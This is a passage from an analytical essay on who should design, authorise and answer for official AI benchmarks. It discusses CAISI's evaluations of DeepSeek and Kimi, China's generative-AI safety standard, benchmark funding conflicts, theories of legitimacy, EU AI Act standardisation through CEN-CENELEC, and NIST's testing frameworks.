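Defenders of the present arrangement can reasonably reply that experts should make these choices because they understand the subject. They can also reply that the agency authorised the choices when it adopted the test. The strength of each reply depends heavily on the test.

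### Tests of hacking skill

The first premise is weakest for tests of software exploitation. In CVE-Bench, a model attacks software with known security flaws, and in Cybench it attempts challenges from hacking competitions. A program can check whether the model succeeded, so the test writer's political views can hardly affect the result.

The shortage of people who can write such tasks may also get worse. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express how well an item separates the best models from one another as

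φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because all the best models solve a much easier item and none solves a much harder one. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and shows how far the item has leaked or developers have trained towards it. Esposito and Zhang argue that as models improve, the cost of writing items hard enough to separate them rises faster and faster, because so few specialists can do it.

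They assume in their model that the cost rises, and support this with data from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour for AI development and benefits if clients think such labour is scarce. The assumption is still plausible, and it strengthens the case for having small groups write the tasks.

But someone still has to choose which kind of hacking to test. CAISI's late-2025 assessment compared two models that anyone can download, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Kimi led by 50.5% to 42.2% on CVE-Bench, but gpt-oss led by 49.5% to 40.0% on Cybench, according to NIST. Chance may explain part of this reversal, because Cybench has only 40 challenges. Still, a government that ran only one of these tests could have announced that either model was better at hacking, depending on which test it chose.

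Which result matters more depends on which attacks a government fears and what it wants to protect. People who are good at writing hacking challenges have no special authority on either question. The first premise therefore holds even here, but only for a few choices. An official could list those on one page and leave the rest to the specialists. CAISI published both scores, so readers can apply their own priorities.

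### The test for Chinese government narratives

Experts are less able to settle which answers are correct when the questions are political. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Part of it measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that serve the Chinese Communist Party. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says the models answered 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these claims as American models did.

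The choice of figure affects how alarming this looks. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 model matched the party's misleading talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. For an English-speaking user, the difference is therefore two or three percentage points, which is real but sounds much smaller than "four times as many".

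CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but NIST did not name them in its announcement. Writing the political questions required deciding which claims were false, and NIST did not identify who had written or checked those questions. The State Department may well have been involved. In July 2025, Reuters reported on a memo about officials at State and at Commerce, CAISI's parent department, who were testing Chinese models with standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. The officials scored whether a model engaged with each question and how closely its answer followed Beijing's line, according to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*.

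American officials who work on China know a lot about its propaganda, but their government is also a party to several of the disputes. The Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a model that omits this misleads its users. But the memo also cited support for China's claims to islands in the South China Sea as an example of a model following Beijing's line, and several countries claim those islands. A model that supported Vietnam's claim instead would be no more neutral, though it might well have scored better.

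Researchers have tried designs that depend less on deciding which claims are false. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of other models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics and 100 about sensitive American ones. R1 stood out on the Chinese topics but not on the American ones, which supports CAISI's finding. However, the comparison models were mostly Western, so the test largely measured difference from Western models, and the researchers acknowledge that Chinese comparison models might have changed the result. A version of R1 that ran on Amazon's cloud service did not stand out at all. This fits poorly with Ticong's conclusion, based on CAISI's results, that the censorship is built into the model.

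*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) takes another approach, pairing each question about China with a similar one about another country. For example, it pairs Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, where American soldiers killed four students, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. For 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its counterpart. This is strong evidence of one-sided censorship, and finding it did not require an official list of false claims. This method also depends on a value judgement, because someone has to decide which events are comparable. Many people would say that four deaths at Kent State are nothing like the killings in Beijing, but readers can at least see the pairings and argue with them.

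CAISI published no matching figure for claims that serve the American government. This is unsurprising, since the president's AI Action Plan had asked it to look for foreign influence. CAISI's findings are good evidence that DeepSeek's models favour the Chinese government's views, but they don't show that American models are neutral.

Scores also depended heavily on the language of the questions. When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points to the test since September, and NIST warned readers not to compare the new scores with the earlier ones.

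Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the wider evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A cautious buyer may well treat that as official advice, which gives the score some public force and supports the second premise, even though nobody banned or fined DeepSeek because of this test. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately reply when Reuters asked them about the earlier tests. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, did not comment on the memo but said that China was building its own system of AI governance, which balanced "development and security".

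### Whether adoption is authorisation

The third premise would be absurd if it required the public to approve every judgement separately. Patients do not vote on the safe dose of a medicine. A parliament gives a regulator the power to set it, the regulator consults specialists, and most people are content with that. On this view, an agency authorises a benchmark by adopting it, and it does not matter whether a professor, a company or a civil servant wrote it.

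This is the best reply to the argument, but it assumes that officials knew what they were adopting. A minister who signs a letter without reading it has legally authorised it, though few would say the minister decided its contents. When an agency's tester takes a benchmark from a public catalogue because the code works and other people use it, the agency has probably not considered how the author weighted the items or who marked the borderline ones. The Regulatory Review essay describes the same problem in government purchasing, where administrators can hand policy decisions to a supplier without realising it.

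Jacobs and Mulligan want agencies to write down what each concept means, how the software measures it and what assumptions that measurement relies on. Some of these choices need only expert review, but others also need the public's attention, such as turning a vague word like "appropriate" into a fixed number or deciding whether false alarms are worse than missed cases. Jacobs and Mulligan point out that American courts have already ruled on how agencies set numerical cutoffs, and those rulings could help identify the choices that call for public input.

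For the chatbot test, for example, the health ministry would decide that an emergency counts four times as much as ordinary sadness, that the pass mark is 85% and that teenagers' messages belong in the test, and it would give its reasons. Psychiatrists would write the messages and mark the replies. The team would have to go back to the ministry to change the weights later, but it could replace a leaked message without asking anyone.

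The few value judgements that could change an official result need approval from someone who has public authority and understands them. The people who write the test don't need a public mandate, and neither does each question. Requiring this approval is a modest demand for a hacking test. In a test of political bias, though, the judgements extend into the answer key, so officials would have to examine a large share of the answers.

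### China's rules for test questions

China's government has settled more of these judgements in writing than the American and European bodies have. Its national standard on the safety of generative AI, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the registration they need. The standard lists 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of a model's output must be free of all of them.

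The details of the test are in a reference appendix. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, summarises them as follows:

| Test | Question bank | Questions used | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Refusal | At least 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |

Under the standard, companies must also answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an attempt to obtain illegal or harmful content. This is sensible, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass easily.

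Some of the categories would be familiar anywhere. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the 2024 document on which the standard draws covered algorithmic bias, personal data and copyright. The document also had rules on how to answer questions about China's political system and history, which CSET considers specific to Chinese censorship. Both governments test for political content they regard as harmful, but their answer keys contradict each other. A model that described the 1989 killings in full would do well on CAISI's test and could fail the Chinese one.

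The standard states no weights, so every unacceptable answer counts the same. If a tester spread 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would get about 32. A model could then give an unacceptable answer to every question on three of the risks, about 97 in all, and still pass with 90.3% of its answers acceptable. The refusal test might catch some of these failures, but a committee that cared most about a few risks would have done better to set a separate pass rate for each.

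Companies that write the questions used to test their own models have a conflict of interest. The standard suggests that companies build and update their own question bank, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. A company that reused the same questions could reach 90% by training its model on them.

More than 40 organisations drafted the standard, including universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies such as DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, whose models must meet it. The standard has clear official authority, which a benchmark from a public catalogue lacks, but the public had little say in it. CSET reports that the standards body often delays publishing the full text of new AI safety standards for months; the text of this one came out two months after the government issued it. If "public authorisation" means only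 that a government approved the test, China's standard has it, but people who cannot criticise their government still have no good reason to accept its answer key.

### Authors with a stake in the result

Conflicts of interest also arise outside China, and they can affect even tests that involve few value judgements. The clearest case is a developer that writes a test for its own models. In 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with leading American models, including OpenAI's. One of the benchmarks it used was FrontierScience, a set of scientific problems that OpenAI had developed.

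CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop one because it disliked the result. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 looked roughly equal to the American models. On other benchmarks in CAISI's set, it lagged behind, according to NIST. Committing in advance is good practice, but it doesn't protect against a benchmark that suited its author's models from the start. CAISI could check for this by repeating the comparison without FrontierScience. If the gap stayed about the same, OpenAI's authorship would not matter much.

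A developer can also pay for a test that someone else writes. The research organisation Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and OpenAI used the results to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that both sides had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3 came out. They also report that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later admitted that not being more open had been a mistake. Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI as a check.

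Branford and Kraft go too far in thinking that behaviour like this invalidates the idea of AI evaluation. If a model does equally well on problems its developer has never seen, the developer's funding has not distorted the score. The secrecy did more lasting damage, because for a time readers had no reason to ask for such a check.

Part-ownership raises similar doubts. In June 2025 Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale AI, the company that wrote the DualChem chemistry benchmark. A government that set a threshold on DualChem would be judging Meta's models, and those of its competitors, with questions from a company that Meta partly owns, though Scale has said it remains independent. If Scale let outside chemists see the questions, they could check whether any developer is favoured.

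Firms that sell testing have a different incentive. The contractors who advise the European Commission on risk thresholds also carry out further studies when it asks, so a worrying result can bring them more work. That is a reason to get a second opinion on a threshold, though it is not evidence that any of them exaggerates.

The groups that write these tests may also spend too little on quality. Esposito and Zhang compare the value of a better benchmark to society with what its producer earns from it. Suppose another $100,000 of checking would prevent bad decisions that would cause $300,000 in losses, but the producer could recover only $75,000 from its customers. The producer would lose $25,000 by doing the extra checking, so it would not do it, even though society would gain $200,000 overall. Esposito and Zhang recommend long-term public funding for difficult tests, with protected questions,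 open procedures and independent oversight.

Public funding would not remove every conflict of interest, because governments have interests too. NIST describes CAISI as key to advancing American leadership in AI, yet CAISI also evaluates models from America's main competitor. This conflict matters little in a hacking test, where a program checks whether the attack worked. It matters more in the DeepSeek narrative test. There, CAISI could have asked historians and lawyers from countries with no claim in the South China Sea to grade a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. It could then have published how often they agreed with its own graders.

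## What makes an official test legitimate, and what standards bodies add

A test is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept its authority. If outside historians had graded CAISI's test of Chinese government narratives, the scores would have been easier to trust, but DeepSeek could still have asked why an American agency's view of its models should carry official weight.

Legitimacy is different from legality. A health ministry might have the legal power to adopt a chatbot test written by the minister's brother, but few people would think they ought to respect it. Legitimacy also differs from validity, which concerns what the scores mean, and from popularity. A test that every chatbot passed would please the companies and go unnoticed by most patients, but that would not make it legitimate. Social scientists who follow Max Weber often use "legitimacy" to mean people's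 actual acceptance of an authority. A survey can measure that acceptance, but it cannot show whether people have good reason for it.

### Input, output and throughput

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people's influence over a decision, for example through elections, and output legitimacy comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials turn public input into results. Officials need to be competent, open and accountable, and to listen to outsiders.

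The health ministry's test of chatbots for people with depression has input legitimacy if patients could argue beforehand about how much a missed emergency should count, and if voters can remove the government that made that decision. It has output legitimacy if people who use the recommended chatbots end up better off. It has throughput legitimacy if the ministry publishes its marking rules, hides the questions from every company and answers complaints.

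In Schmidt's account, input and output can partly make up for each other. Although good throughput cannot make up for a policy that voters reject or that fails, bad throughput can discredit one that is popular and works. If the ministry let one company see the questions, people would have reason to distrust the ministry's list even if that company's chatbot was the best.

Tests from small groups rely mainly on output legitimacy, which comes from producing good results, because the public has little influence over them. When nobody can observe the results, as with a test of dangerous chemistry, this legitimacy depends almost entirely on evidence that the test is valid. Weak evidence then damages the test's legitimacy as well as confidence in its accuracy.

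### A perfect test from a private company

In one hypothetical case, a private company owns a chemistry test that identifies every model that would give substantial help to someone planning an attack, and no others. Everyone knows the test is this accurate. Without any government involvement, the company persuades the largest cloud providers to refuse any model that fails.

Even with no wrong answer keys, leaked items or margins of error to complain about, developers can object that the company alone decided how much help is "substantial". That decision is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear in return for good chemistry tutors. The company could also move the line next month, or quietly exempt a model it had invested in. Voters who disagree cannot remove its directors or make them explain themselves. Further proof of the test's accuracy would not answer any of these complaints.

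A valid test gives people a reason to believe its results, but they need a further reason to obey whoever runs it. A government would be reckless to ignore the company's results. It could use them as information and then decide for itself which models to restrict.

### A useless test from an elected assembly

A democratic parliament could spend a year on a test of whether chatbots are safe for people with depression. Patients and companies could speak at public hearings, newspapers could follow the debate, and members could approve the test by a large majority. The test could still measure politeness instead of safety, passing chatbots that apologise nicely whether or not they notice that someone is in danger.

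A company whose blunt but careful chatbot fails the test has some reason to comply anyway. It had its say, it can campaign for a change, and no legal system could work if companies obeyed only the rules they found sound. But this reason is weaker than for a tax, because parliament can set a tax rate by voting for it but cannot make a politeness test measure safety that way. Members approved the test to protect patients, so an official who kept enforcing it after discovering the fault would be working against that purpose. If members saw the evidence and kept the test regardless, patients and companies would have much less reason to accept it.

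Parliament can correct its mistake by replacing the test, without losing any authority. The private company's test is already perfect, so to make it legitimate the company would have to give control of the threshold to someone who answers to the public.

Real tests are neither perfect nor useless, but the two cases suggest what they need. A public authority should decide what a test is for and what consequences a score has, and there should be enough evidence that the test serves that purpose. People who find a fault also need a way to report it to someone who can change the test. Otherwise, as evidence against the test accumulates, even a parliament's approval becomes a poor reason to accept the results.

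### The case for leaving it to experts

Some people would drop the public part. Their best argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Ministers already have reason to keep attackers from getting help with chemical weapons. If specialists recognise dangerous models more reliably than ministers do, then on this view ministers should follow the specialists, and a vote would not make their authority more legitimate.

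A public process could make things worse, because the companies with the most to lose can afford the best lobbyists. It would also give up small groups' advantages in skill and secrecy. Defenders of expert authority can point to central banks, which many countries made independent to stop politicians from cutting interest rates to win votes before an election.

The philosopher David Estlund replies that knowing better does not make someone the boss. A doctor may know how you should eat without having the right to make you eat that way. Raz's argument is stronger than this reply suggests when people agree on the aim and can check the experts' record. Hacking tests come close to meeting both conditions, because hardly anyone wants a model to break into hospitals, and a program can confirm a successful attack. Chemistry tests have an agreed aim but lack a record that people can check. Tests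 of political narratives often have neither, so Raz's argument fails for them.

The example of central banks supports giving experts authority only over how to reach a goal that someone else has set. In many countries a government or legislature sets the goal, such as stable prices, and the bank's specialists choose the interest rate that should achieve it. They also publish their reasons and appear before parliament. This arrangement would suit AI tests well.

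### What a consensus standard requires

Standards organisations offer another basis for authority. They invite everyone with an interest to help write a technical rule, and they publish it only when the participants broadly agree. In 2000, a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The principles have practical force because WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards.

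In Circular A-119, the US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of standards written only for government, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The body that writes such a standard must have an appeals process and meet the four requirements below.

| Requirement | What it means for a standards body | What usually happens with a small group's test |
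|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested people can take part on fair terms | The group chooses its own members |
| Balance | No single interest dominates | The mix depends on who pays and who applies |
| Due process | Participants get notice, time to study drafts and a fair hearing for conflicting views | Academic or in-house reviewers comment |
| Consensus | Participants generally agree after considering objections | The authors agree among themselves |

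ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group. This does not require unanimity, so a lone objector cannot block a standard, but the committee has to deal with the objection. That rule would have helped the disabled people in the earlier example who objected that a test of demeaning language ignored being called "inspirational". A committee would have had to consider their point, even though a research team could leave their email unanswered.

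However, agreement on a standard shows only that the participants could accept the text. The European Commission considered whether companies could use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management. It decided that they could not, because the standard and the Act differed in their aims and in their basic understanding of "risk". ISO's management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act covers harm to other people's health, safety and rights. Experts from many countries had agreed on a standard that suited its own purpose but was not valid for the Act's, and more consensus would not have revealed the problem.

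### How a European standard gains legal effect

European law gives some consensus standards much more force than a recommendation. The process has seven steps, according to the Commission's account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. **Request.** The Commission formally asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular legal requirements. For AI it asked for ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
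2. **Drafting.** A committee called JTC 21, which the two bodies set up in 2021, writes the text. Experts join through the standards body of their own country. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers, who advise on the law but neither draft nor vote.
3. **Public enquiry.** The national bodies collect comments on the finished draft from anyone interested.
4. **Vote.** The national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC then ratify and publish the standard.
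5. **Review.** The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. Its checklist includes whether any tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
6. **Citation.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard now benefit from the presumption of conformity.
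7. **Objection.** A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission has promised to review the draft AI standards with its own staff instead of the outside consultants it often uses. In February 2025 about a dozen officials did a practice review of all the existing drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. A benchmark from a public catalogue gets no comparable check before an agency uses it. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are not good enough, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

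### Two court rulings

In October 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private organisation, because the standard formed part of EU law. The case involved an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, which had used crushed stone from a supplier called Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which can make it swell, and the building cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard.

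The judges relied partly on the European Commission's control over the process, including what they called "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. This made it harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for the standards. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates business lobbying, that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this hard to reconcile with the case law. By February 2026 the Commission acknowledged that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but still maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies.

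In the second case, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. Standards bodies sell their texts, and the Commission refused to release them for free. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the two groups, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

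The ruling is good for legitimacy but creates a problem for AI tests that rely on secret questions. If CEN and CENELEC put a held-out chemistry test into a harmonised standard and the Commission cited it, anyone could request the questions, including developers, who could then train their models on them. An exception for dangerous material might be possible, but a standard would more sensibly describe how to write, protect and replace test questions without including them.

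The judges ruled on finished standards and took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not yet law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The public can therefore read a standard once it has legal effect, but cannot find out which arguments shaped it or who made them.

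### Where the AI standards stand

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, almost three and a half years after the request. The remaining standards were still in development on 21 October.

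CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 covers one of the ten subjects, the quality management system that a company needs if it supplies high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. It sets out how the company should organise responsibilities, documents and controls over a product's life. This is useful, but the standard contains no set of questions or pass mark that officials could use to test a model.

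The delay was also one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the late standards among the reasons compliance had become too burdensome. Rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The people these rules protect will therefore wait at least a year longer. Elected politicians approved the postponement, but an unelected committee had left them little choice.

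None of the ten subjects concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It points developers to its code of practice, but following the code brings no presumption of conformity. So no consensus standard yet covers the tests of chemistry, hacking and loss of control that the Commission has bought from contractors, which are the European tests that give small groups the most influence.

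### Who sits on the committee

The value of a consensus depends on the range of people who take part, and even the Commission does not know exactly who they are. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the Commission said it had no documents showing them. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not their employer.

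The only figures come from a questionnaire that the committee's own group on inclusiveness sent in March 2025. According to the European Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate the work.

Both could be right. The Commission gave no response rate, and "independents" can include consultants who work for technology companies. Suppose 52 of 100 experts are counted as outside industry, and 15 of them are independent consultants. If three of those consultants have technology companies as clients, that leaves 49 outside industry, a minority. The complainant therefore wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount also doesn't show how much work each person does. Someone whose employer pays for two days a week can draft text and attend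 every meeting, while a volunteer may struggle to find time to read the papers.

Groups outside industry have real influence in some areas. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the work on inclusiveness, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS mostly follows the discussions. The EU helps pay for this, with average yearly grants of €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to the trade unions, but these grants must cover standards on every subject, from toys to machinery.

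The Commission defends a central role for industry by saying that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. That is a good reason to include companies in the process, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, made this distinction when she opened her inquiry. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* describes the AI standards as involving "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

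Corporate Europe Observatory proposed that the standards bodies follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that supplies AI. That is true, but the standards bodies could instead publish each expert's employer and clients and still let all of them take part. A code of conduct currently forbids participants to reveal who said what in a meeting, which may help people to speak frankly. Publishing names and employers would not break this rule.

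The European Commission (2025) had told the group that data protection and copyright prevented the wider release of minutes and member lists. It said that anyone interested could register with their national body and ask to take part, so in effect people had to join in writing the rules to see who else was writing them.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed their work properly and was trying to involve more of civil society (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she urged the Commission to press the bodies for more openness and made several suggestions (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her suggestions are not binding,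 but they are well timed, because the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the 2012 regulation that governs the whole system (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). Lawmakers could include a duty to disclose affiliations in the new law.

### NIST's zero drafts and AI 200-2

The American agency NIST has tried to speed up consensus by doing much of the writing first. In March 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", which are nearly complete proposals for standards. NIST asks the public which topics matter, publishes a short outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after more comments. It then submits the result to a standards organisation, whose members can change it before they agree to it. People who cannot spend years on a committee can comment by email while the text is still easy to change.

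NIST chose two topics. The first is how to document AI models and datasets for the public, and NIST released a full draft on it in July 2026. The second is testing, which NIST calls "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV). NIST (2025) invited comments on an outline of the testing draft, with a deadline of 12 September 2025. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026, 16 months into the pilot, so starting with a small group does not guarantee speed.

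The planned document would define terms, explain how the parts of a testing programme depend on one another and help organisations choose an approach that fits their aims. It would not specify test methods. Even if a standards organisation adopted it quickly, an official could not use it to decide whether a 65% threshold in chemistry was sensible. But it might require whoever chose the threshold to state the purpose first.

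On 7 August 2026, NIST published a draft that sounds very similar, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2). It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. The AI system goes through several "events", as in a decathlon. These events and various "tools" produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the depression chatbot, an event might be a series of simulated conversations, and a block might be how reliably the chatbot detects danger. NIST took comments until 6 October.

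It would be natural to assume that AI 200-2 is the overdue zero draft on testing, but NIST has not described it as one. The announcement of AI 200-2 does not mention the zero drafts or any plan to submit the framework to a standards organisation. NIST last updated its page on the zero drafts a week before the framework came out, so its silence there means little. The two overlap a good deal: both are general frameworks for testing, and NIST asked for comments on the definition of TEVV in AI 200-2 while planning a section of definitions for the zero draft. NIST may well reuse material from one in the other. For now, AI 200-2 is an agency's guidance with a comment period, and the testing zero draft is an outline on its way to a standards organisation. (Neither is the same as AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks.)

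AI 200-2 also favours customised tests over a shared one. ANSI, which coordinates the American standards system, describes it in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". Customised tests are more likely to be valid for the organisation that designs them. But two agencies that follow the framework faithfully could test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions, and the framework would give the developer no reason to accept one agency's result over the other's.

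### What consensus costs

The European delays show that a consensus process can be too slow for a fast-moving subject. DualChem took 20 months, which already risked leaving it out of date. A benchmark that took as long as EN 18286 would probably become too easy for the best models before anyone could use it officially.

Standards bodies can work faster by involving fewer people, but their work then loses some of its legitimacy. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the two European bodies asked JTC 21 to let a small drafting group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards by the last quarter of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the fast track, which also cut the number of stages before publication, could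 undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A small group that a committee appoints and whose drafts it can still criticise is better than one that answers to nobody, but the committee was still relying on a small group, which is the arrangement consensus was meant to improve on.

Taking part is also expensive. A charity that assigned one employee for a day a week until the first AI standard was produced would have used about 160 working days, not counting travel. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process, its cost and a lack of specialist skills still hold back groups outside industry, despite the grants. The EU-funded programme StandICT has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts, or very roughly €7,800 each, which helps an academic but covers only a small part of a year's work. Since consensus depends on who keeps objecting, organisations that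 can afford to attend every meeting have an advantage, and rules about openness do not remove it.

These drawbacks are worth accepting for the parts of a test that change slowly and affect everyone. For the depression chatbot, a standards committee could decide how to sample messages from patients, how many psychiatrists should mark each reply, how to report their disagreements and when to retire a question. A company that failed would know that its competitors had faced the same procedure and that people outside the ministry had agreed to it. The committee should still leave the weights and the pass mark to the ministry, and the messages themselves to a small team of specialists.

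## Who answers for an official test, and what secrecy changes

If a chatbot that the health ministry recommends misses an emergency, patients will want to know whose mistake it was. The specialists may have written unrealistic test messages, the testers may have used the wrong settings, or the ministry may have set the pass mark too low. A member of parliament can question each group about its own part if different people do these jobs, but outsiders cannot tell which part failed if one office does them all in private.

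### What accountability consists of

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a person or body that can question it and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens calls that person or body a "forum", which may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or an employer. A full description of such a relationship covers who must explain, to whom, about what, and what happens if the explanation is poor.

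Accountability differs from openness. An agency that publishes every test record is still not accountable if no reader has the power to act on them. A spy agency is accountable if it explains itself in private to a committee that controls its budget, even though the public learns little.

An official AI test involves four jobs, and the people who do them have different things to explain:

| Job | What they answer for | A question they should be able to answer |
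|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | The items and the answer key | Why does this reply count as wrong? |
| Running it | The settings, the records and the checks for cheating | Would another team get the same score? |
| Setting the threshold | The balance between mistaken bans and mistaken releases | Why 65% and not 70%? |
| Deciding what follows | The action against the model or its developer | Why restrict this model but not its rival? |

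Giving these jobs to one office removes checks. Suppose the agency bans any model that scores above 65% on its chemistry test, and a model from a company the minister likes scores 67%. If one office does all four jobs in secret, it can decide that the threshold was 70%, or rerun the test with less time for reasoning until the score drops to 64%. Staff may do this in good faith, because they expected the model to pass and looked for a reason why it hadn't. This would be much harder if another body had fixed the threshold and the settings in advance.

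Separate groups also catch more mistakes. If one reviewer misses 20% of the errors in a test, and a second reviewer independently misses 20% of those, 4% get through. If the second reviewer shares all of the first one's assumptions, close to 20% still get through.

Dividing responsibility for a test among separate groups has drawbacks, because the people who wrote the test usually know best how to run it, and every extra group that handles the items could leak them. A country doesn't need four agencies for each benchmark. It matters most that the people who produce the score don't work for whoever wants a particular result, and that someone records the threshold before testing starts.

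### The classified benchmark

The United States has given most of these jobs to a few officials. Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop the classified hacking tests within 60 days of 2 June 2026. NIST has only a consulting role.

The White House order also tells the three to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials. The order names nobody else to apply the threshold to particular models, so the director presumably does that too, using a test that the NSA helped to write.

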